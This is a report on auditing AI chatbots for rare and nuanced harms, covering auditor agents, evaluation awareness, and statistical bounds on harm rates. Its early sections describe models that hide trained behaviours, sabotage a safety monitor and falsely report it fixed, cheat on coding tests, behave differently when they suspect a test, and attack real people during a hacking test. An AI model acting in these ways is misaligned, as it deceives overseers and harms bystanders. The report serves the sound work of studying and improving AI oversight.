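A larger test, *AuditBench*, followed in March 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An auditor agent that could only chat with the target found the behaviour about 37% of the time. With the best tools, which used another model to generate widely varied prompts, the agent found it more than 50% of the time.

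Success varied widely between behaviours. The agent reliably caught flattery, which appeared in nearly every reply. It often missed behaviours that depend on context, such as being unduly positive only towards people who worked at Anthropic. The chat-only agent never found the fault in one group of models that subtly argued against regulating AI. A tool that puts the model's internal activity into words raised success in that group to 88%. Outside auditors who can use only the public product would not have such a tool.

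Even the 37% is generous, because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate every guess, and up to nine could be false accusations even when one was right. Better tools don't always help. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed good evidence when tested on their own, but agents called them only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, or failed to recognise the evidence when they saw it.

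People can make up for some of these failures. For a blind test described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it. One of them, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the functions that detected deception, then reported that the monitor was fixed. Anthropic's internal version of Petri audited the three saboteurs and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours.

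The tool's summaries and scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence got lost when the tool combined them. For instance, ten transcripts with the maximum score of 1 would add less than 0.005 to the average across 2,100 transcripts. The two harmless models were also unusually erratic, which raised their averages. Treutlein and colleagues note that the tool would have caught the saboteurs by itself if it had compared them with the public version of Sonnet 4.5. But a real audit may not have such a well-behaved model for comparison, so somebody should always read the worst transcripts as well as the averages.

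These saboteurs made no effort to behave well under examination. A model that recognised the audit as a test might have done so.

### When the target suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model behaves better as a result, the audit will make it look safer than it is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of clues that can reveal a test, and Petri's developers use the same distinction. Some clues come from the environment, such as an implausible user or a tool whose results contradict each other. Others come from the task, because few real users give a model secret files, unlimited authority and a reason to misuse both. Auditors can remove the clues in the environment, but removing those in the task may also remove the temptation they wanted to test.

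Petri 2.0 added a second model that checks each of the auditor agent's moves and sends back any that seem unrealistic to be rewritten. Together with more carefully written seeds, this reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, counting only cases where the target's output mentioned that it might be in a test. However, the new seeds buried the opportunities to misbehave in ordinary material, and some targets missed them. A score can therefore improve because the target missed an opportunity to misbehave, which isn't evidence that it would have behaved well had it noticed.

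A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore used a measure that doesn't rely on what the target says. They show a judge, which is also an AI model, one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is real. They repeat this with many real transcripts and calculate:

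realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the audit transcript as the real one ÷ all pairs

A judge that couldn't tell the difference would produce a realism win rate of about 50%. The study applied the measure to audits for reward hacking, in which a model follows the literal instructions of a task but doesn't fulfil its purpose. The auditor agent asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a software bug without changing the tests, one of which no honest fix could pass. The realism win rate was 4.6% when the auditor agent had to invent everything, and rose to 32.8% when it had real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work from. The judge often called the invented material "too clean", but did so much less with the real material.

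The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This is some evidence that the earlier, cruder audits were not badly misleading for this model and this behaviour. It is only weak evidence that realism doesn't matter, because the judge still picked out the audit about two times in three, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being audited. Also, with only 50 audits in each condition, a standard significance test would detect a true rise in the cheating rate from, say, 30% to 45% only about a third of the time. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

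Real materials helped much less when the task itself was the clue that it was a test. In a scenario that gave the target a chance to prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the seed, and reached only 19.3% with both changes. They also had little success auditing sycophancy in chat, where many nuanced harms occur, even after giving the auditor agent real messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations to imitate.

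Newer models may be more sensitive to tests. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the drop is large enough that auditors shouldn't assume the March result holds for current models.

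UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and even if it does, it may act no differently. But at this rate, only about four runs in 100 would show what the model does when the thought doesn't come up, so auditors have almost nothing to compare with.

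Anthropic uses a stricter measure. It examines the model's internal activity with specialised tools and counts a transcript only if awareness of a test appears to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

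A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on evaluation awareness, describes work at Google DeepMind in which Gemini models recognised that a scenario was artificial and took it for a puzzle. They then behaved less ethically, in one case treating blackmail as the solution. An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 suggests that such behaviour should not be dismissed as play-acting. During a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed.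 They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves more doubt when the model suspects a test, since the suspicion may be the reason for it.

### What automation does well

Despite these problems, auditor agents can review far more material than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. At a minute each, one person would need more than 75 working years to read them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, much narrower search had missed a set of transcripts,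 one of which contained the fourth incident, so a broad search helps only if it includes the right records.

Automated audits are fast enough to make more questions worth investigating. Anthropic says that Petri can test a new idea about a model's behaviour with minutes of hands-on work. If a reviewer thinks the electricity company's chatbot is "slightly off", a colleague could write ten seeds in the morning and read the transcripts that afternoon. That would make it much easier to meet the three-day limit on following up vague concerns.

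Automated audits are also easy to repeat. The company can run the same seeds on every new version of its chatbot, which would be tedious and expensive with people playing the customers. The conversations will differ each time, so the company should run each seed several times. It should also keep the auditor agent and scoring model the same, or rerun the audit on the old version of the chatbot when either changes. Otherwise a better auditor agent could make the new chatbot look worse.

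Automation can also spare people some distressing work. To test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, somebody has to write messages as a person in crisis, perhaps hundreds of times, and somebody has to read the replies. An auditor agent and a scoring model can do most of this. People still have to read the highest-scoring transcripts, which are likely to be the worst, so they see less distressing material overall, but more of it in each transcript they read. Employers should consider this when deciding how many of these transcripts one person reads in a day.

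## Rare harms: what a clean test result can show

The electricity company's auditors can now run thousands of test conversations, so they test for a failure that should almost never happen. The chatbot might tell a customer who depends on a ventilator at home that a planned power cut needs no preparation. An auditor agent holds 500 conversations in which a customer mentions both the ventilator and the cut, and the chatbot gives safe advice every time. This is a clean result, meaning that the test found no harm. It is good news, but the failure could still happen, and the company needs to know how often.

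### The rule of three

If the harm rate is p, the chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a harm rate of 1%, all 500 conversations would go well less than 1% of the time, so the auditors can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, all 500 would go well 61% of the time, so the clean result is hardly evidence against that rate.

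Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in a 1983 article called *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* For 500 clean conversations, the bound is 0.6%, or 1 in 167. The true harm rate could be zero or close to the bound, and the test cannot distinguish between them, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate.

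The number of trials needed grows quickly as the harm gets rarer. To exclude a rate above 1 in 100,000, auditors need about 300,000 clean trials. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 100 harms a day. The figure of 300,000 assumes that the scoring model detects every harm. If it missed half of them, the auditors would need about 600,000 trials.

### How much a clean result should change the odds

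The rule of three gives a bound, but a company or regulator also wants to know how far the result should change its mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two hypotheses, a higher harm rate and a lower, acceptable one. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first divided by its chance under the second:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

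Multiplying the odds of the higher rate before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio near 1 means the test barely changed the odds.

Kaur usually sets the lower rate at half the higher one, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. Suppose a test has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, the probability falls only to 49%.

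A clean result is strong evidence against common harms but very weak evidence against rare ones. If harms occur at a 1% rate, 520 prompts should produce about five, so finding none would be surprising. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of that size would probably produce none anyway.

Solving for n gives the number of prompts that a clean test needs for a chosen likelihood ratio:

n ≈ −ln(likelihood ratio) ÷ (higher rate − lower rate)

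The table gives Kaur's results, again with the lower rate at half the higher one. The second row uses a different standard, another form of the rule of three.

| What the clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave under a 5% chance that a system with this harm rate passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
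| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The stakes determine which row applies. Kaur shows that a regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, should demand the hundredfold cut. That takes 915 prompts for a harm with a 1% rate, which is easy, and over 92,000 for a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000.

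Every developer can run only a limited number of independent prompts. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can change the odds within that limit. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of a harm that occurs at a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. The ceiling applies to passive benchmarks, which put a fixed list of prompts to the model, and relabelling or averaging the results afterwards does not raise it. Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other evidence. The paper does not identify any harm as this rare, since the rates for the most catastrophic ones, such as help with weapons, are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

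Clean results would still be weak evidence about the rarest harms if Kaur had chosen two rates that were further apart. Even comparing against a system that never causes the harm would only halve the number of prompts the formula requires, and today's benchmarks have too few prompts for the rarest harms by a factor of a hundred or more.

Kaur compared eight widely used test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts required for a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 required for 0.1%, as the largest has 2,100. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time. The comparison covers only the suites' size. One suite measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so a clean result on either would mean something different from one on AdvBench.

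Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than bounding a single model's harm rate. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Each of the eight suites would give a chance of between 15% and 59%.

### What a single failure proves

Suppose instead that one of the 520 prompts had produced a harm. Kaur calculates that this result and a clean one are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 1.33 in 1,000. The single failure is stronger evidence if the harm is rarer than that, and the clean result is stronger if it is more common. At a 1% rate, the clean result is 1.4 times as strong.

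A 1% rate would produce about five harms in 520 prompts on average, while the lower rate would produce between two and three. A result with just one harm is therefore also evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than a result with none. Kaur's comparison does not mean that a clean test cancels out a failure somebody has already seen.

For very rare harms, a single failure can at most double the odds of the higher rate, which is a modest change. But if the auditors can reproduce the ventilator failure and have checked that the transcript is genuine, they know the chatbot can fail in this way, however many clean trials they run. For a harm this serious, that may be enough reason to delay a release while someone finds the cause.

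### Why real tests prove less than the formulas suggest

All these calculations treat each prompt as an independent trial. In practice, test writers often start from a few templates and produce many variations of each, and a chatbot that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling:

effective number of trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

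Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose the auditor agent based its 500 ventilator conversations on 20 templates, with 25 versions of each, and that ρ is 0.1. The effective number is 500 ÷ 3.4, or about 147, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. This correction is approximate. The auditors also can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because every conversation had the same outcome, so they have to take it from an earlier test or assume a cautious value.

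Developers' reports often omit the information readers need to make this correction. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is more relevant to users.

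Rewording a prompt can still reveal harmful behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword about 300 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Repeating the same request can also reveal harmful replies. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful reply to only 1.6% of the original requests when it always chose its most likely words. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 varied replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. A test that samples one reply per prompt can miss most of these harmful replies.

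A second problem is that test prompts may not resemble real use. The rule of three bounds the harm rate only for the kind of conversation that the auditors tested. If the chatbot fails when customers write in broken sentences, and every test message is neatly written, even a million clean trials would not reveal the failure. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. This difference is partly deliberate, since the benchmarks imitate people who want to misuse a model and most users don't want to. There is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

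Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, used software to remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and a scoring model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to test their forecasts. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

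The simulation was most useful where behaviour changed. For types of misbehaviour whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the only model whose rates the researchers forecast without seeing the outcome, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues blame most of the large errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect they can fix.

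Even a perfectly realistic simulation can be too small to catch rare failures. OpenAI says that the method cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Outside auditors also seldom have access to real conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of older chats, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still informative.

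### Failures that nobody thought to look for

The forecast that was too low by a factor of 21 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI was not tracking it at the time, so a clean result on every known type of misbehaviour would have been no evidence about this one. Williams and colleagues later found that an AI model searching the simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before the release. They call this evidence encouraging but limited, because it comes from one fairly common behaviour.

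Auditors cannot list the failures they have not thought of, but they can estimate how often such failures will turn up. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought it to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. In the chatbot audit, each type of failure is a species. Suppose that people read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and sort them as follows (the numbers are invented):

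| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No problem | 960 |
| Lectured the customer about money | 25 |
| Kept repeating a question | 9 |
| Quoted the wrong tariff | 3 |
| Promised a refund that did not exist | 1 |
| Revealed another customer's address | 1 |
| Told a customer to reset the meter by hand | 1 |

The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of conversations:

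chance that the next conversation shows a new type ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the 1,000 conversations. Its type would be missing from the other 999 only if it was one of the three types that occurred once. So 0.3% of the conversations have a type that appears in none of the others, and the next conversation should have a new type about as often. If the chatbot has 10,000 conversations a week, about 30 of them will involve a type of failure that is not in the table.

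With a sample this small, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for its error, which works out to about 16 percentage points either way for 1,000 conversations. That is the worst case, and the estimate is usually much more accurate. Böhme tested the estimate on six programs, using software that generated random inputs for a combined 8.2 months, and found that it was reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on.

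The method can also help when a test finds no failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing estimate is then an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose an error, because an error would be a type of result the test hasn't seen yet. This works only if the auditors sort the harmless conversations into types too. If they label them all "no problem", the estimate is zero because no type occurs exactly once, and that is far too optimistic. In that case they should use the rule of three.

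Good-Turing estimation assumes a random sample. Many testing programs generate more inputs like those that recently produced new behaviour, and Böhme warns that this biases the estimate. Auditor agents do the same when they follow up an interesting reply. The estimate also misses any failure that the readers did not recognise and labelled "no problem".

### Searching for failures

Nearly all conversations in random tests go well, so auditors looking for a rare failure can search where it is most likely. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds such a search to Bloom, the tool that generates test scenarios for one chosen behaviour. The auditor agent holds several conversations for each scenario and changes its approach based on which ones scored highest. The software also steers the target's replies. For each word, it combines the target's usual probabilities with those of the same model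 instructed to show the behaviour, and it excludes words the target would almost never choose without those instructions. The resulting replies are plausible for the target, but ordinary sampling would rarely produce them.

Skapars and Manino tested four small open models for eight behaviours. With the same computing time, their search method drew out more of the behaviour than plain Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Under plain Bloom, one model looked more than 30 points safer than another on three harmful behaviours, but under their method the two were equally bad.

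An auditor can find an example of a failure without learning how often it happens. Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary replies it took to find one that scored as highly as a single steered reply, and the count ranged from 11 to 898. In one model, steering raised the scores for two behaviours by similar amounts, but finding an ordinary reply that scored as highly took 63 replies for one behaviour and 898 for the other. An auditor who knew only the scores could not have told which behaviour users were more likely to encounter.

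Skapars and Manino argue that examples are more useful to developers than probabilities, because developers can study an example to find the cause of a failure and use it to train the behaviour out. That is right for repairs, but a company deciding whether to switch off its chatbot also needs to know whether the failure happens every day or once in ten years. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) adds that a search can mislead by finding failures too rare ever to occur in practice, or by missing more likely ones elsewhere.

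What if a determined search finds nothing? Kaur shows that the answer depends on how well the search separates unsafe systems from safe ones:

likelihood ratio of an unsuccessful search = (1 − chance of success against an unsafe system) ÷ (1 − chance of success against a safe system)

Suppose a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to provide as much evidence. Now suppose a more aggressive search succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptably safe ones. One failure then cuts the odds by only a third, and five independent failures provide less evidence than one failure of the first search. If a search succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems,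 its result provides no evidence about safety, however high the success rate.

The same reasoning applies when a search succeeds. Skapars and Manino's method found several conversations with the highest possible score for every model and every behaviour, including the models that looked safest. Finding one therefore does little to show which model is worse. The average score and the number of attempts needed are more informative because they vary between models.

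Auditors rarely report the success rates needed for this calculation. To measure the success rate against unsafe systems, they need models with known faults, like those in AuditBench, where the chat-only auditor agent succeeded about 37% of the time. Even if that agent never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would reduce the odds of a fault by only about a third. The measured rate will also be too high if the real target behaves better when it detects a test and the practice model does not. The success rate against safe systems is harder to measure, because someone first has to establish that a system is safe.

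Trials are also easy to miscount. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has carried out one search, not 100 independent trials. A second trial requires someone else to start over without seeing the first expert's results.

### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use a small test to estimate the risk of rare failures. A prompt that produces a safe reply once might still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. They measure this probability for each prompt in the test, then extrapolate from how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows.

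Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a harm probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found a pattern in which it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a harm probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The original test may have produced no harmful replies, yet the forecast is that some user will send a prompt that often leads to harm.

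The forecasts were useful but not precise. Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with almost three-quarters for a simpler method. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful reply.

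Each forecast depends on only the ten riskiest prompts in the test, so one unusual prompt can change it a lot. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because they lacked the resources to check anything larger. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has shown that the pattern continues that far. They also assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, so the method does not solve the problem of unrealistic tests.

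The forecasts also require the harm probability of each prompt, which may be far too small to measure by running the prompt repeatedly. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem, called low probability estimation, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to predict how often random inputs would lead very small models to produce one particular word, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Their best method was importance sampling, in which researchers deliberately make the rare event more common and then correct the estimate to account for the change.

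Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful replies. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it, collected that version's replies, and gave each harmful reply a weight:

weight = probability of the reply from the original model ÷ probability of the reply from the unsafe version

The sum of the weights, divided by the total number of replies, estimates how often the original model would cause the harm. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is 50 × (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need hundreds of thousands of replies to find a few such cases. In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. They also used the results to predict the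 worst-case risk from prompts they had not tested, much as Jones and colleagues had done.

This is probably the best of these methods for a developer, but most outside auditors cannot use it because it requires access to the model's weights. It also relies on a scoring model to classify replies as harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from fairly small models.

Importance sampling is harder when the prompt is rare rather than the reply. Researchers then have to find prompts that trigger the failure, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest events the search often finds none. The estimate is then zero, and auditors again have a clean result they don't know how to interpret. Wu and Hilton also tried to avoid the search by fitting a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating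 from it. This method can produce an estimate without any examples of the failure, but it was less accurate than importance sampling.

Another option, which needs only chat access, is to break one very small probability into several larger ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep the share that produced the worst replies, create variations of those prompts whose replies are at least as bad, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth three times, and 30% of the final group reach the level that counts as severe, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. The method took as few as 200 queries. So far they have tested it on extremely long and repetitive replies, which software can score easily. Their prompts are random strings of word fragments, and they say the results should not be read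 as rates in real use. The method is better suited to comparing models under identical conditions.

For the ventilator failure, the company can do something simpler, because it has records of real conversations. Suppose they show that 1 in 2,000 customers mentions a ventilator and a planned power cut. If the auditors rewrite their test so that its 500 conversations genuinely differ from one another and resemble the real ones, and the result is still clean, the harm rate in such conversations is below about 0.6%. The rate across all conversations is then below 0.6% ÷ 2,000, or 3 in a million. With conversations drawn at random, the auditors would have needed a million clean trials to reach the same bound. But the calculation covers only the customers whom the company found when it searched its records. A woman who writes that her husband "can't breathe without his machine" may be missing from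 both the count and the test.

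## Nuanced harms: where automated scoring goes wrong

The estimates of rare failures depend on a reader or scoring model recognising the failure, which is often difficult with nuanced harms. If a scoring model can't recognise what is wrong with one lecture on budgeting, having it score 10,000 of them won't reveal the problem.

### Why scoring models misjudge nuanced harms

Whether advice is harmful can depend on who is asking. Skipping breakfast is harmless dieting advice for most people, but it can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate health and financial advice from three leading chatbots on a seven-point safety scale. Without any information about the user, the judge rated the advice about 5, or "safe". When given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same advice about 3, or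 "somewhat unsafe". Part of this drop may occur because the judge gives almost any advice a lower rating when told that the user is vulnerable, and no experts checked its ratings.

Other harms develop over many turns. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 chatbots on conversations with a simulated teenager, using 106 scenarios written by clinicians. When a chatbot set a limit, such as declining to give a diagnosis, the software copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. In one case, the chatbot kept to its limit when the teenager accepted it, but when the teenager kept asking, the chatbot said by the seventh message that the teenager had depression. Across all the chatbots, this kind of pressure raised the failure rate on mental-health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points. A scoring model that read only the first answer would have missed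 these failures.

Signs of harm can also be spread across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases where one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks ordinary by itself. Auditors who sample single conversations at random will rarely draw both, so neither a person nor a scoring model can connect them.

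A chatbot can also do harm by leaving something out. Suppose a teenager mentions giving away their favourite things, and the chatbot praises their generosity but never asks about suicide. No sentence in that reply is harmful, so a model that scores replies for harmful content has nothing to flag. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where such signs came up, counting a case as a failure if the chatbot failed in any version of the scenario. They then told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

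A scoring model can catch an omission if its instructions describe what a good reply would contain. Mock and colleagues wrote 22 such criteria with help from clinicians, and the scoring model checked each conversation against one criterion at a time. This method works only for omissions that somebody anticipated.

Some judgements require professional or cultural knowledge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six AI judges' ratings of the same replies to about 350 requests, in English and five other languages. The judges were fairly consistent about violence and other overt harms, but much less so about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of that advice unsafe, on the grounds that an AI model should not give it at all, and the other judges disagreed. Cultural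 sensitivity was the least reliable criterion. On requests about violence and similar harms, one judge's cultural sensitivity verdicts matched across languages only 58% of the time. The study had no expert labels, so it does not show which judges were right.

Scoring models can also rate a description of harm as harmful. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) cites a case in which someone wrote online that strangers had shouted a racial slur at his brother-in-law. Automated moderation treated this account of racism as toxic. Similarly, a tool may flag a group's friendly conversation if it doesn't account for the group's dialect or for insults the group has reclaimed.

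Finally, a scoring model can inherit the blind spots of the people who labelled its examples. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people in the United States rated how toxic about 6,800 posts would be to the group each post mentioned. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post, and members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. But in posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

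Existing moderation tools agreed with the members' labels only 63.6% of the time on average, and 59.6% when the post came with a surrounding conversation. About 60% of the posts in the data set were labelled harmless, so a tool that never flagged anything would have done about as well. AI models wrote the posts and conversations, so the figures may differ for real ones.

### Can auditors specify these harms in advance?

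*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, August 2026) argues that auditors cannot fully specify the harms of personalised systems outside real use. It focuses on "experiential harms", which users themselves recognise and find distressing, and leaves aside slurs and other content that nearly everyone considers harmful.

Cha believes audits commonly rest on three mistaken assumptions, one of which is that a test without memory or a real user can reveal how the system behaves. Cha cites research showing that personalisation changes a model's behaviour, even on standard benchmarks. In one study, a GPT model was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* to users with women's names. A single film recommendation is harmless, but someone who gets such suggestions for months may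 reasonably feel stereotyped.

Another assumption is that members of a group agree about what harms them. Cha cites psychological studies in which they disagree, for example about cultural appropriation. This is a problem even for ModelCitizens, since three members cannot represent a whole group. The last assumption is that harm stays the same over time. A user might at first enjoy recommendations for food from their own culture but later find them reductive.

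Cha objects to solving this by letting the system learn what each user finds harmful, because people whose views differ from the system's defaults would have to do most of the correcting. They would also have to reveal more about themselves to companies they may have good reason to distrust.

The evidence shows that personalised models behave differently and that people differ in what they find harmful. None of the cited studies measured how many harms a simulated audit would miss. The conclusion is also partly true by definition, because if a harm consists of what a user experiences, no simulation can settle whether it occurred. It is more useful to ask how well auditors can predict such experiences, and simulated users and longer conversations do help with that.

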